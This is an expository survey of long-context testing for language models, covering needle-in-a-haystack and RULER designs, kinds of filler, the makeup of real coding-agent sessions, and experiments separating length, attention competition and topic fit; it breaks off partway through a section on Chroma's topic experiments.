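# Filler-padded and naturally coherent long contexts as test conditions for language models

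## How long-context tests are built and filled

Long-context tests measure how well a language model uses information when its input runs to many thousands of words. Testers usually reach that length by padding a short task with unrelated text. A model that passes at 100,000 tokens has therefore shown that it can find something in that much padding. Few experiments directly test whether this result predicts how well the model performs 100,000 tokens into a real working session, in which a person and a model have spent hours on the same piece of software.

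A token is the unit of text a language model reads. It is roughly three quarters of an English word, so 100,000 tokens are about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. The context is everything the model can read when it produces its next output: instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier replies. The context window is the maximum size of the context. *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) traces the rapid growth of context windows from 2,000 tokens in Meta's first LLaMA model to 128,000 in LLaMA 3 and a million in some other models.

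### One needle test, step by step

The best-known design is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which the developer Greg Kamradt released in November 2023. The tester hides one fact (the needle) in a long, separate text (the haystack) and asks the model to retrieve it. Kamradt (2023) provides a script for running the test in *Needle In A Haystack*.

The tester first picks a fact (the needle) that the surrounding text (the haystack) does not contain. The usual needle is a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The haystack comes from a folder of essays by Paul Graham, an investor and programmer. For a 100,000-token test with the needle halfway down, the script reserves 200 tokens for system messages and the answer, joins essays end to end, cuts them to the remaining length, and inserts the needle about 49,900 tokens from the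 start. The tester then asks the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco is.

Tests differ in how they score the answer. Kamradt's script has a second language model grade it, while Wang and colleagues compute how much of the needle sentence appears in the reply. The choice can change the ranking of models. When Dai, Pechi and colleagues (2024) scored by word overlap in *DENIAHL*, GPT-3.5 scored lower than the much smaller Llama 2 7B because it rephrased the needle while Llama copied it. The researchers then read the answers themselves and found that all of GPT-3.5's were correct.

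A single trial is weak evidence, so the tester repeats the procedure over a grid of lengths and depths and colors each cell by its score, typically green for a hit and red for a miss. Kamradt ran the first grid on OpenAI's GPT-4 on November 8, 2023, and the second on Anthropic's Claude 2.1 on November 21. The number of trials per cell varies considerably between grids; Wang and colleagues ran one. A later version of Kamradt's script can also hide several needles at once, spacing the rest evenly through the text after the first.

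An earlier, simpler test appeared in May 2023 in *Landmark Attention*, where Mohtashami and Jaggi used it to check their method for letting a model look up distant blocks of text. The prompt tells the model that important information is hidden in irrelevant text. It then repeats a few short sentences, beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue," gives a pass key (a random number between 1 and 50,000), repeats the sentences again, and asks for the key. Mohtashami and Jaggi drew 50 keys for each length, put each at a random position, and took the first whole number in the output as the answer. The ordinary LLaMA 7B model could find the key slightly past its training length of 2,048 tokens and then failed completely. The modified version still found it at far greater lengths. Repeated sentences were good enough for this test, which only checked whether the model could retrieve information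 from that far back.

By April 2024 near-perfect scores on both tests were common, although the same models failed elsewhere, and a team at Nvidia built a harder family of tests. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, wrote 13 tasks in four groups, all of which a script can generate from a few settings:

- **Retrieval.** The needle becomes a template that assigns a "special magic number" to some key. Keys and values can be words, seven-digit numbers or 32-digit identifiers. The haystack can be the grass-and-sky sentences, Graham's essays or, in the hardest setting, nothing except other needles with other keys. Some versions ask for several numbers at once.
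- **Tracing.** The script scatters a chain of assignments through noise (X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, X3 = X2), and the model must list every name that holds the value.
- **Aggregation.** The whole input is a list of words, and the model must return the most frequent ones.
- **Question answering.** The script takes a passage that answers a question and surrounds it with other passages from the same dataset.

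Hsieh and colleagues generated 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, so a model that accepts all six lengths is tested on 39,000 prompts. They defined a model's "effective length" as the longest input at which its average score stays above 85.6%, the score of Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. GPT-4's claimed length was 128,000 tokens, but its effective length was 64,000.

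### Why padding became standard

Filler, the haystack text that serves only to make the context longer, takes almost no effort to produce because a script can repeat the same sentences indefinitely. The tester writes the needle, the fact the model must find, and so knows the correct answer. If that fact is a fresh random number, the model cannot recall it from training data instead of reading the context.

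The strongest scientific reason for padding is that it changes the length of a test without changing the task, so testers can ask the same question at 1,000 tokens and at 100,000. *Context Rot* (2025), a study by the retrieval-software company Chroma, contrasts this with Graphwalks, an OpenAI test in which the model searches a network of random codes. A longer Graphwalks input contains a larger network, so a falling score could come from the length or from the harder search.

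Test builders also had few alternatives to filler. Wang and colleagues noted in December 2024 that natural documents longer than 128,000 tokens were scarce and came from few fields, and that tests at a million tokens relied almost entirely on synthetic tasks.

These tests assume that the choice of filler doesn't affect the results. Chroma pointed out in July 2025 that hardly anyone had checked this, though earlier work had given reason to doubt it. Wang and colleagues observed that very different procedures were all called needle tests. One group hid a magic number in a collection of books, while another tried three haystacks and got markedly different results from them. Dai and colleagues filled the context with pairs of random strings instead of prose and had the model look up one pair. Llama 2 7B tended to miss pairs in the middle of the list when the strings were numbers and pairs near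 the end when they were letters, even though the number of pairs and their length in characters stayed the same. This difference would not have appeared if the filler had no effect, but it comes from one small model with a window of about 4,000 tokens, so it is weak evidence about other models.

Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether RULER's variable-tracing and word-counting tasks represent anything people do, because they had no realistic long tasks that were easy to score. They recommend RULER as a convenient check on behavior and advise against preferring it to more realistic tests.

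### Kinds of fill

The material that testers put in the haystack now ranges from noise to the tested model's own work.

| Fill | Example | What it adds besides length |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | "lamp seven although river cobalt", and so on | Nothing to understand |
| A repeated sentence | "The grass is green", thousands of times | Grammar and heavy repetition |
| Unrelated prose | Graham's essays around a fact about a San Francisco park | Meaning, and an argument that runs on |
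| Prose on the same topic | Papers on information retrieval around a fact about a search-ranking model | Vocabulary in common with the needle |
| Rival statements | "The magic number for Oslo is 54321", where the needle gives 12345 | A competing answer |
| Stitched sessions | Separate chats joined into one history, one of which mentions a gardening workshop | Dialogue, with no thread from one session to the next |
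| Another model's work record | One model's file reads, edits and failed tests, which the tester hands to a second model | Actions, tool output and someone else's errors |
| The model's own record | The same kind of material, which the tested model produced earlier in the run | The model's own choices and mistakes |

Random tokens, repeated sentences and most unrelated prose are neutral filler, which neither resembles nor contradicts the needle. Random strings are not neutral when the needle is itself a random string, as in the lists of Dai and colleagues. A distractor is text related to the question that does not correctly answer it. Chroma wrote a needle about the best writing tip from a college classmate and added a distractor about the best tip from a college professor. A rival statement is a distractor that has the same form as the needle but gives a different value for what the question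 asks about. RULER's extra needles share the needle's form but are not rival statements, because each gives the number for a different key.

A stitched history is a long chat or work record that a tester assembles from sessions produced separately. Chroma used LongMemEval, a set of such histories, and kept 306 questions with histories of about 113,000 tokens each. Each answer depended on only about 300 tokens, so more than 99% of each history was effectively filler, though it looked like conversation.

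Stitched chats usually reach the model as a prefilled history, a record of earlier turns that the tester places in the context and that the tested model did not produce in that run. Another model's work record is also prefilled, and the model's own record is too if the tester copies it from a previous run. This last case is easy to miss when a test claims to use "the model's own" history.

### What a working session contains

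An organic context is one that built up in use, each part written in response to what came before, including the model's own outputs. The best-documented cases are agents, systems in which a language model works on a task by calling tools such as a file reader or a command line. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, give the growth of such a context as a recursion. Write H(i) for the whole context before the model's i-th call. Then, leaving formatting aside,

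H(i+1) = H(i) + reasoning(i) + message(i) + tool call(i) + tool result(i)

where the plus sign joins text end to end. The model writes its reasoning, message and tool call after reading H(i), and the result depends on the call. This is a real difference in structure from a needle test. A tester can swap one Graham essay for another and leave everything else in the prompt as it was. Alter an early tool result in a session, and the model's next call may change, and with it all the text that follows.

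Coding agents often work with more than 100,000 tokens in context. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of these agents, reports a median of about 126,000 tokens already in the context at each step with Claude and about 116,000 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a tenth of Claude's steps, the figure was above 467,000. Each step usually adds little, with medians of under 900 tokens of new input and about 250 (Claude) or 180 (Codex) tokens of output. Two years earlier, Hsieh and colleagues thought that scores at different lengths should ideally be weighted by how often those lengths occur in real use, but they used two invented weightings instead, one favoring long inputs and the other short ones.

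Most of the text in an agent session comes from tools. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in preliminary experiments that tool output made up around 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. In *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied real users' sessions with newer models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Tool output was again the largest share, and it kept growing as the session did. He, Fan and colleagues could compress the explanations and code in this output heavily without much harm, but the output also contains file paths, identifiers and checksums in which one wrong character can ruin a later action. These details are the closest thing a session has to the needles in a needle-in-a-haystack test, but nobody asks for them by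 name, and a detail that is useless now may decide an action several steps later.

People write little of the text in sessions with coding agents. *Codified Context* (2026) reports 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 autonomous agent turns across 283 sessions. More than 80% of the prompts had 100 words or fewer.

Users' own messages are often corrections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on about half of their prompts. Across all the agents in the collection, only 59% of the code they produced remained in what users finally saved. Early adopters who opt in to logging may not be typical, and a language model classified which prompts were pushback. Even so, this much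 revision means that a long session contains a good deal of outdated text. Unless something removes it, the discarded version of a function stays in the context with its replacement, much like a rival statement that was once the right answer.

Yuan and colleagues ran two open-weight models through Claude Code on five sets of benchmark tasks and found that error messages, stack traces and rejected patches from failed commands also stay in the history, where the model rereads them at every later step. In the worst case, Google's Gemma 4 with reasoning switched off made 2,757 attempts to edit files on a set of data-analytics tasks, and 95.4% of them failed. One of those runs lasted 786 turns.

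Failed runs also tended to be longer. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with reasoning accumulated an average of 79,200 tokens when it failed and 44,400 when it succeeded. But on the software tasks of SWE-bench Pro, Gemma without reasoning had shorter failures, at 72,300 tokens, than successes, at 82,200. Logs are therefore a poor guide to the effect of length. A context is often long because something went wrong early or because the task was hard, and a model that does badly at 80,000 tokens may have been doing badly at 20,000. Padding has the serious advantage of avoiding this confusion.

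Long sessions also don't always keep their full text. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) follows one heavy user of Claude Code over about four months. Besides 59 main sessions, the logs contain 154 continuations that began when a context neared its limit and the software replaced the older conversation with a summary. *TraceLab* found that such large reductions in context are rare, so they may matter mostly to people who work the way this user did.

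These figures come almost entirely from coding, and they describe contexts without testing what a model can do in them. Settling the matter would require testing the same model at the same length in padding and in a session it built itself, and there is still little evidence of that kind. Experimenters have mostly studied the properties one at a time. Some keep the filler neutral and change only its length. Others vary how well the needle fits its surroundings and whether the text flows, write questions that share no words with the answer, or add competing statements. For tests closer to real use, they join chats together or give an agent a history with the mistakes left in. Most studies measure accuracy, but a smaller group measures refusals and whether the model keeps to its goal.

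## Whether length alone harms performance

When adding neutral filler lowers a model's score, testers attribute the drop to length, though it could come from either the number of tokens or their content, since the model processes the filler with everything else. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by making the filler emptier, moving from prose to blank space and then to tokens masked from the model's attention. The results conflict, partly because the emptiest fillers harmed performance for reasons other than length.

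### Early evidence from short reasoning tasks

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, wrote true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. In one example, one paragraph states that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton, another states that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie Baker, and the model must decide whether Samantha Arnold is younger than Julian Barton. They padded the questions from about 250 tokens to 3,000 and tested five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 68%.

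Levy and colleagues tested several types of padding. Passages from books usually lowered accuracy more than paragraphs taken from other questions of the same kind, which surprised them because they had expected book text to be easier to ignore. In the most extreme version, they padded the prompt only by repeating the two relevant paragraphs, so the model had no irrelevant text to search through or ignore. Accuracy still fell as the prompt grew, though for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than with irrelevant text. The five models are long out of date, so the size of the drop means little now, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the view that only distracting content does harm.

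### Whitespace and hidden filler

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took ordinary short problems, split each into its information and its question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. They used four sets of problems:

- GSM8K, which consists of school-level math word problems
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects
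- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- VarSum, their own task, in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them

Most of the work used two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

Du and colleagues first used Paul Graham's essays as filler. At 30,000 tokens, Llama's MMLU score fell by 24.2 points, from 63.2%. When asked in a separate run to recite the problem and the question word for word, the model did so for 97% of the problems, the same rate as without filler. Du and colleagues concluded that the model could find the information but failed to use it. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a model that can recite a problem in one run may still overlook part of it when solving it in another.

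Next they replaced the essays with whitespace, which carries almost no meaning. In one example, the prompt contains x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces and a question about the value of x3. The model wrote that x2 equals 100 and then, three steps later, that it did not have the value of x2.

Whitespace between the information and the question also increases the distance between them, so Du and colleagues ran another version with all the whitespace at the start. Finally, they masked the filler, which stops the model from attending to it but leaves the position numbers of the other tokens unchanged. The table gives the losses they measured, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

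| Task and model | Score without filler | Whitespace in between | Whitespace at the start | Masked filler in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum, Llama | 96 | 48 | 20 | 50 |
| VarSum, Mistral | 68 | 28 | 17 | 34 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 88 | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| GSM8K, Mistral | 70 | 30 | 8 | 15 |
| MMLU, Llama | 63 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| MMLU, Mistral | 54 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| HumanEval, Llama | 57 | 32 | 18 | 50 |
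| HumanEval, Mistral | 35 | 11 | 10 | 8 |

Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, and the scores without filler differed by up to about six points between runs, so individual results are imprecise, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. Even with the information right next to the question, whitespace lowered scores by up to 20 points on Llama and 17 on Mistral. With the filler masked, scores still fell by at least 7.9 points in every case, and on some tasks they fell more than with visible whitespace. Du and colleagues took this as proof that length by itself hurts performance, even when nothing distracts the model and it finds the information it needs.

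Larger commercial models mostly held up better. With 30,000 spaces between information and question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, about 3 on HumanEval, 1 on MMLU and nothing on VarSum. Gemini 2.0 lost less than 4 points on any task and gained 6 on GSM8K. (The published figures for Claude are identical for VarSum and HumanEval, which looks like a copying error.)

Du and colleagues also tried having the model recite the relevant information and then solve the problem in a fresh, short prompt. When the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The long context was clearly hurting the model as it solved the problems, but the fresh prompt removes both the essays' length and their content, so the result doesn't show which was responsible.

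### A retrieval test with a visible control

Whitespace and masking isolate length only if they don't harm performance in some other way. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu checked this in November 2026 with a very simple retrieval task. Each context contains the needle "The secret code of the river is 4821." at a random depth, and ends with a request for the river's code and the start of the answer, "The secret code of the river is". Liu then measures the probability the model gives to the correct number, which detects much smaller changes than counting right and wrong answers.

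Every trial has a short version and three long ones. The long ones share a needle, position, question and length, and differ only in the text around the needle. Liu defines the loss as the natural logarithm of p(short)/p(long), where p is the probability of the correct code. The loss is measured in nats, and a loss of one nat means the probability has shrunk by a factor of e, about 2.72. The table shows the median losses of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, at 32,000 tokens.

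| Condition | What surrounds the needle | Median loss in nats | Probability left, relative to the short version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Nothing | 0 by definition | 100% |
| Neutral | Random numbers | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| Masked | The same numbers, hidden from attention | 1.20 | 30% |
| Competing | Sentences in the needle's form, each with a code for one of 51 nouns | 4.76 | 0.9% |

The neutral condition had two other versions, one with random words and one with a single repeated sentence. At 32,000 tokens, none of the three fillers harmed performance when visible, and accuracy was between 96% and 99%. When Liu hid the same fillers, accuracy fell by almost half, to between 48% and 54%.

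The likely reason is how models keep track of order. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which makes the attention between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. In training, the places between two distant tokens are filled with other tokens that the model can attend to. Masking removes those tokens but keeps the distance. When Liu repeated the MMLU experiment, Liu masked the filler by deleting it and raising the later position numbers by the same amount, so positions might run from 1 to 100 and then continue at 30,101. Training contains no such gaps. The harm also varies between models. Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the five Liu tested, lost only 0.1 to 0.4 nats from masking.

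Whitespace has a similar problem. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, 53.9% with the same amount of masked filler, and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace. At 2,048 tokens, whitespace caused no such drop. Liu does not explain the difference. Very long runs of blanks are probably rare in training data, which would make them an unusual input. Whatever the cause, whitespace is a poor way to measure the effect of length, since it lowered the score by 23 points while visible neutral text lowered it by less than two.

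The measurements of Du and colleagues still hold. Liu repeated their masked MMLU test with 1,000 questions on two other models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. But the masking and whitespace results are now much weaker evidence that length alone harms performance, since both methods add something odd to the input. Masking leaves a gap in the positions, and nobody can say how much of the loss Liu found comes from that gap, because Liu has no MMLU results with visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens. The best evidence from Du and colleagues is now their test with Graham's essays, which are ordinary readable text and leave no gap, yet lowered the MMLU score of the Llama model they tested by 24 points.

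There is also a theoretical argument that length causes trouble. Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) prove in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* that attention with RoPE becomes unpredictable as the context grows, whatever the text contains. It stops favoring near tokens over much more distant ones, and which of two tokens gets more attention can change with their position. Qwen2.5 uses RoPE, yet it still looked up the code almost perfectly at 32,000 tokens, so any effect at that length was too small to spoil an easy lookup.

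### Attention share

Liu's explanation for the cheapness of neutral text is that tokens compete for a fixed amount of attention. When a model is about to produce a token, it gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The needle's weight is its attention share, written a*:

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

s* is the needle's score, s_j is the score of another token j, and the sum runs over all other tokens. Only the differences between scores matter, so the needle's score can be set to 0.

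Suppose that the context has 32,000 filler tokens and each scores 14 below the needle. Each adds e^(−14), or about 0.00000083, to the bottom of the fraction. Together they add 0.027, and the needle's share is 1/1.027, or 0.97. Now add ten tokens that score only 1 below the needle. Each of them adds e^(−1), about 0.37, which makes 3.68 in total. The share drops to 1/4.71, or 0.21. One of these close competitors takes as much attention as 440,000 tokens of filler. (Ten more would only bring the share down to 0.12, since each addition takes a slice of what is left.)

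By the same formula, if the filler scored 10 below the needle instead of 14, the 32,000 tokens would cut the needle's share to 0.41, even without a close competitor. Neutral filler is therefore harmless only as long as the model scores the needle far above it. A question that repeats the needle's own words, as Liu's does, presumably makes that easy.

These example scores are invented, but Liu measured real attention shares. A model has many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights. For each setup, Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the needle in the short version and averaged the share they gave it just before the answer. This average was 0.51 to 0.77 in short contexts, depending on the model, and 0.17 to 0.31 among competing sentences. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. A model can apparently lose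 about half of its usual attention to the needle before its answer gets worse.

Liu then compared how well attention and length predict the loss, using 126,473 trials on five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The predictor for attention was log(1/a*), which is 0 when the needle has all the attention and grows as its share shrinks. Depending on the model, it explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while the logarithm of the length explained 2% to 8%.

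This comparison unfairly favors attention, because the trials varied only fourfold in length (512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens), while their content ranged from harmless numbers to flat contradictions. Liu found much the same on two models at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, where attention explained about a third of the variation and length 2% or 3%, but that range is also only fourfold. In contexts without any contradiction, the attention measure, log(1/a*), explained only 2% to 10% of the variation, so most of its explanatory power comes from the difference between contexts with and without a contradiction. Liu also measured attention and loss in the same run and never changed the attention to test its effect, so a low share of attention may accompany the failure without causing it.

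### Contradictions in the competing condition

Liu drew the nouns at random, so some of the competing sentences gave the river a different code. These rival sentences caused nearly all of the drop in performance. At up to 2,048 tokens, the five models lost 0.02 to 0.34 nats on average in competing contexts without a rival sentence, and 1.38 to 3.24 nats in those with at least one. Accuracy was at least 97% without a rival and between 25% and 52% with one. In a separate check, Liu inserted up to five extra sentences about other nouns, and their number explained less than 0.3% of the variation in loss.

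Longer contexts also contained more rivals, averaging 0.8 at 512 tokens and about 50 at 32,768. The loss in the competing condition therefore grows with length even if length itself has no effect.

The prompt also doesn't mark 4821 as the right code, so even a perfect reader who finds two codes for the river can only guess between them. With n rivals, the best guess is right about once in n + 1 times, so the average loss is at least roughly ln(n + 1) nats, which is 0.69 for one rival and 3.9 for fifty. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 nats with one rival at 2,048 tokens and a median of 4.76 at 32,000. A large part of the loss therefore arises because the question no longer has a single answer, and only the remainder can be attributed to the model. A working session usually contains some clue, such as the order in which two versions of a function appeared.

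None of this affects the neutral condition, which is the part of Liu's work that bears on length. Its result is solid but narrow. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B has neutral results at 32,000 tokens. Three of the other models did equally well up to 4,000, but the fifth, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens, which cut its probability for the right code by more than 40%. All the attention results come from looking up one sentence. Liu accepts that length may still harm reasoning, and the collapse on MMLU with whitespace shows that a model can do badly on a long input even when it contains no rival.

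### Reasoning and counting in newer models

Newer and larger models do lose accuracy on reasoning tasks with ordinary visible filler. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labeled as old data, before self-contained problems, so the models had nothing to look up in the plays. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 89.6%. On 400 olympiad math problems, all five models in the study lost accuracy, from 2.5 points for Gemini to 9.8 for gpt-oss-120b.

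All five also reasoned less before answering. On the olympiad problems, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 11,900 tokens of reasoning with Shakespeare's plays before the problem, compared with 24,200 without them. The plays did not seem to confuse the models, which mentioned them briefly if at all. Most of the reasoning they cut was checking. On easier math problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only slightly sooner than usual but wrote 36% less after it.

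Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the plays themselves caused this by removing the last 64 tokens from almost finished reasoning and letting the model continue. The model stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without filler, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of filler before the same reasoning.

Competition for attention is a poor explanation here, because Shakespeare's plays contain nothing that competes with the answer to an olympiad problem. The topic of the filler also made little difference. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% instead of 64.0%, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% instead of 67.8%. These results are better evidence that long input harms performance than the masking experiments are, because the models saw normal text with no gaps. They still don't completely isolate the effect of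 length. A few hundred tokens of unrelated text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on the easier problems by 18%, and with more text the reduction reached about 50%. Some of the effect seems to come from having any irrelevant text before the problem, and the rest grows with the amount of text.

Shorter reasoning may not be the only cause of the errors. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on examples with irrelevant text added. After training, its reasoning was nearly as long with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare as without, but its accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%.

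Neutral filler has little effect on other tasks. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026), models judged many small items in one prompt and added up the results, for example by counting positive reviews. Success collapsed as the number of items grew toward 2,000. Adding seven rounds of the grass-and-sky sentences to each item raised the average length from 136 to 326 tokens per item, but with the number of items fixed, success stayed about the same. The number of items therefore mattered far more than the number of tokens. However, Chen and colleagues marked the start and end of each piece of filler as irrelevant context, which makes it easier to skip than text in a real document.

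Researchers can also remove the filler from a padded test. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) did this with BABILong, which scatters simple facts about people and objects through the text of old books. A script kept every fact and cut the book text until only a quarter of the prompt remained. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 19.6% to 27.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 32.5% to 42.9%. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained less than two points, which is within the noise.

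Arjmandi thinks the stronger models had no room to improve. That is plausible for GPT-5.5, which already scored 93%, but Opus scored only 72.5% with the full text. On questions that combine two facts, Opus got 90% right with no book text and only 40% in prompts of 32,000 tokens. Cutting those prompts to a quarter of their length left it at 35%. Each of these figures comes from only 20 questions, but the drop from 90% is too large to be noise. The filler substantially lowered Opus's accuracy on these questions, and removing three quarters of it did not help. The median prompt in the whole test was only about 7,000 tokens, a small fraction of the context coding agents routinely work with.

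## Whether the hidden fact fits its surroundings and whether the text flows

The experiments on length mostly used filler that had nothing to do with the needle. Several researchers suspect that this makes the needle too easy to find, and they recommend "coherent" contexts instead. The word covers three different properties:

- **Fit.** The needle belongs with the haystack, as one biography belongs in a collection of biographies.
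- **Flow.** The sentences of the haystack come in a sensible order, each following from the one before.
- **Language.** The haystack consists of ordinary sentences instead of random tokens.

A text can flow even if the hidden fact doesn't fit its surroundings, and the reverse is also possible. When a sentence about a San Francisco sandwich is inserted into Paul Graham's essays, the essays flow but the sentence doesn't fit. In a set of biographies in random order, one more biography fits well, but the text flows very little.

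### Biographies among biographies

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, tested fit with LongBioBench, in which the needle and the haystack are both short biographies of fictional people. For each person, a script draws a full name, birth date, birthplace, hobby, university, major and city of work, and puts them into handwritten sentence templates. One sentence gives the hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez as collecting radio-controlled models. A biography takes about 105 tokens, so a context of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,250 people. The script has only 100 first names to choose from, so about a dozen other people in a context of that length share a first name with the person in the question.

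In the simplest task, the model gives one attribute of one person. Harder versions ask for attributes of two, five or ten people, or use first-person biographies, where the name appears only at the start. In the reasoning tasks, the model subtracts or ranks ages, or uses a statement that one person has the same birthplace as another. Yang and colleagues ran 18 models on 800 questions per task and length. On almost every task, nearly all the models were close to perfect at 2,000 tokens, so they were able to do the tasks at that length. Three models averaged over 85% on the retrieval tasks, but none averaged more than 66.5% on reasoning.

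To measure the effect of fit, Yang and colleagues kept the biographies that a question needed and replaced all the others with Graham's essays. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a small Alibaba model with a million-token window, scored 7.9% lower among biographies than among essays in simple retrieval, and 28.3% and 88.9% lower in harder settings where it had to retrieve more. Yang and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points or percentages of the score with essays. On either reading, the largest gap means the model got at most about 11% right among the biographies.

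Some of this growth probably comes from the scoring, because an answer to a question that needs several facts counts only if all of them are right. If the model found every fact among the essays and 92.1% of the facts among the biographies, and its misses were independent, then among the biographies it would get two facts right 85% of the time, five facts 66% of the time and ten facts 44% of the time. This compounding could produce a gap of 28.3% without any change in how the model searches, but not a gap of 88.9% with ten facts or fewer.

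Yang and colleagues conclude that the model uses the mismatch between the needle and the surrounding text as a shortcut. In a collection of essays about startups, the only sentence that gives someone's birthplace is almost certainly the needle, so the model hardly needs to check whose birthplace it is. Among biographies, it has to match a full name against hundreds of similar ones. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes the needle in RULER's tasks as a string that stands out by its "clear irrelevance to the rest of the passage".

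But replacing biographies with essays also removes every other statement about birthplaces and hobbies. In a separate experiment with the same model, Yang and colleagues held the length and task constant and found that scores fell markedly as more of the other biographies contained the attribute in question. Similar statements therefore probably account for some of the gap between biographies and essays, and perhaps for most of it. They don't strictly compete with the hidden fact, since each concerns a different person. Liu found that sentences of that kind did little harm when the model only had to look up one code, but those contexts were no longer than 2,048 tokens.

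The form of the needle also matters. Some models were better at calculating the age difference between two people than at retrieving two attributes, even though the calculation also requires finding both ages. Yang and colleagues suspected that these models find numbers more easily than words. When they split the retrieval results by attribute, three models (InternLM3-8B, ProLong-8B and the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B) scored highest on birth dates, while the million-token version of Qwen did not show this pattern. This split is better evidence than the comparison between tasks, because the calculation prompts contained two worked examples and the retrieval prompts contained none. The pass-key test and most of RULER's retrieval tasks use random numbers as needles, so they may be easier for some models than finding the names, places and reasons that people look for in documents.

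### Padding that looks like the evidence

Padding that resembles the hidden fact may accidentally supply a second answer. Sileo (2025), in *Logic Haystacks*, used formal logic to rule this out. The context is a numbered list of statements in simplified English, such as "Everyone who is happy is rich" and "Mary is happy". The model reads a hypothesis, in this case that Mary is not rich, and must name the lines that together contradict it. The same grammar generates every line from a small stock of names and predicates, so the relevant and irrelevant lines look alike.

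Sileo built long lists by merging shorter ones. After each merger, a theorem prover (a program that derives what follows from a set of statements) checked the list for contradictions, and Sileo's script removed lines until the list was consistent. Sileo kept only problems in which every line of evidence is necessary, so that each has exactly one right answer. The longest lists have 2,048 lines, or about 25,000 tokens. For comparison, Sileo made an easier version that replaces the irrelevant lines with random single sentences from Graham's essays.

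The models tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and several sizes of Llama 3, were all nearly perfect on the ordinary needle test up to at least 32,000 tokens. They did much worse with matching lines than with essay sentences, and their scores were already falling sharply at 128 lines. When the contradiction depended on two lines, no model scored above 20% with 1,024 lines, which is only about 12,000 tokens. Gemini was far better than the others at finding a single contradicting line among matching ones, a difference that would have been hard to see with essay sentences.

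Both versions are lists of unconnected sentences, so flow cannot explain the difference. Fit and competition still change together, because the matching lines reuse the names and predicates in the hypothesis. This overlap seems to matter, since the lines the models wrongly chose tended to share words with the hypothesis.

The shortcut has limits. With essay padding, models often chose sentences from the essays, though these did not clearly contradict anything. When Sileo hid the hypothesis among the other lines instead of stating it in the question, the task remained hard even with essay padding, although a few statements about happy and rich people should have been easy to spot there.

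### Changing only the topic

Chroma came closer to varying fit alone. It wrote eight needles about writing advice, a common theme in Graham's essays, and eight about search-ranking models, a common theme in its collection of research papers. After checking that neither haystack already answered the questions, it put both kinds of needle into both haystacks. Chroma used the same general design in all its needle experiments, with 18 models (among them GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), eight input lengths and 11 needle positions, for a total of 194,480 calls. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The needle's position made no notable difference.

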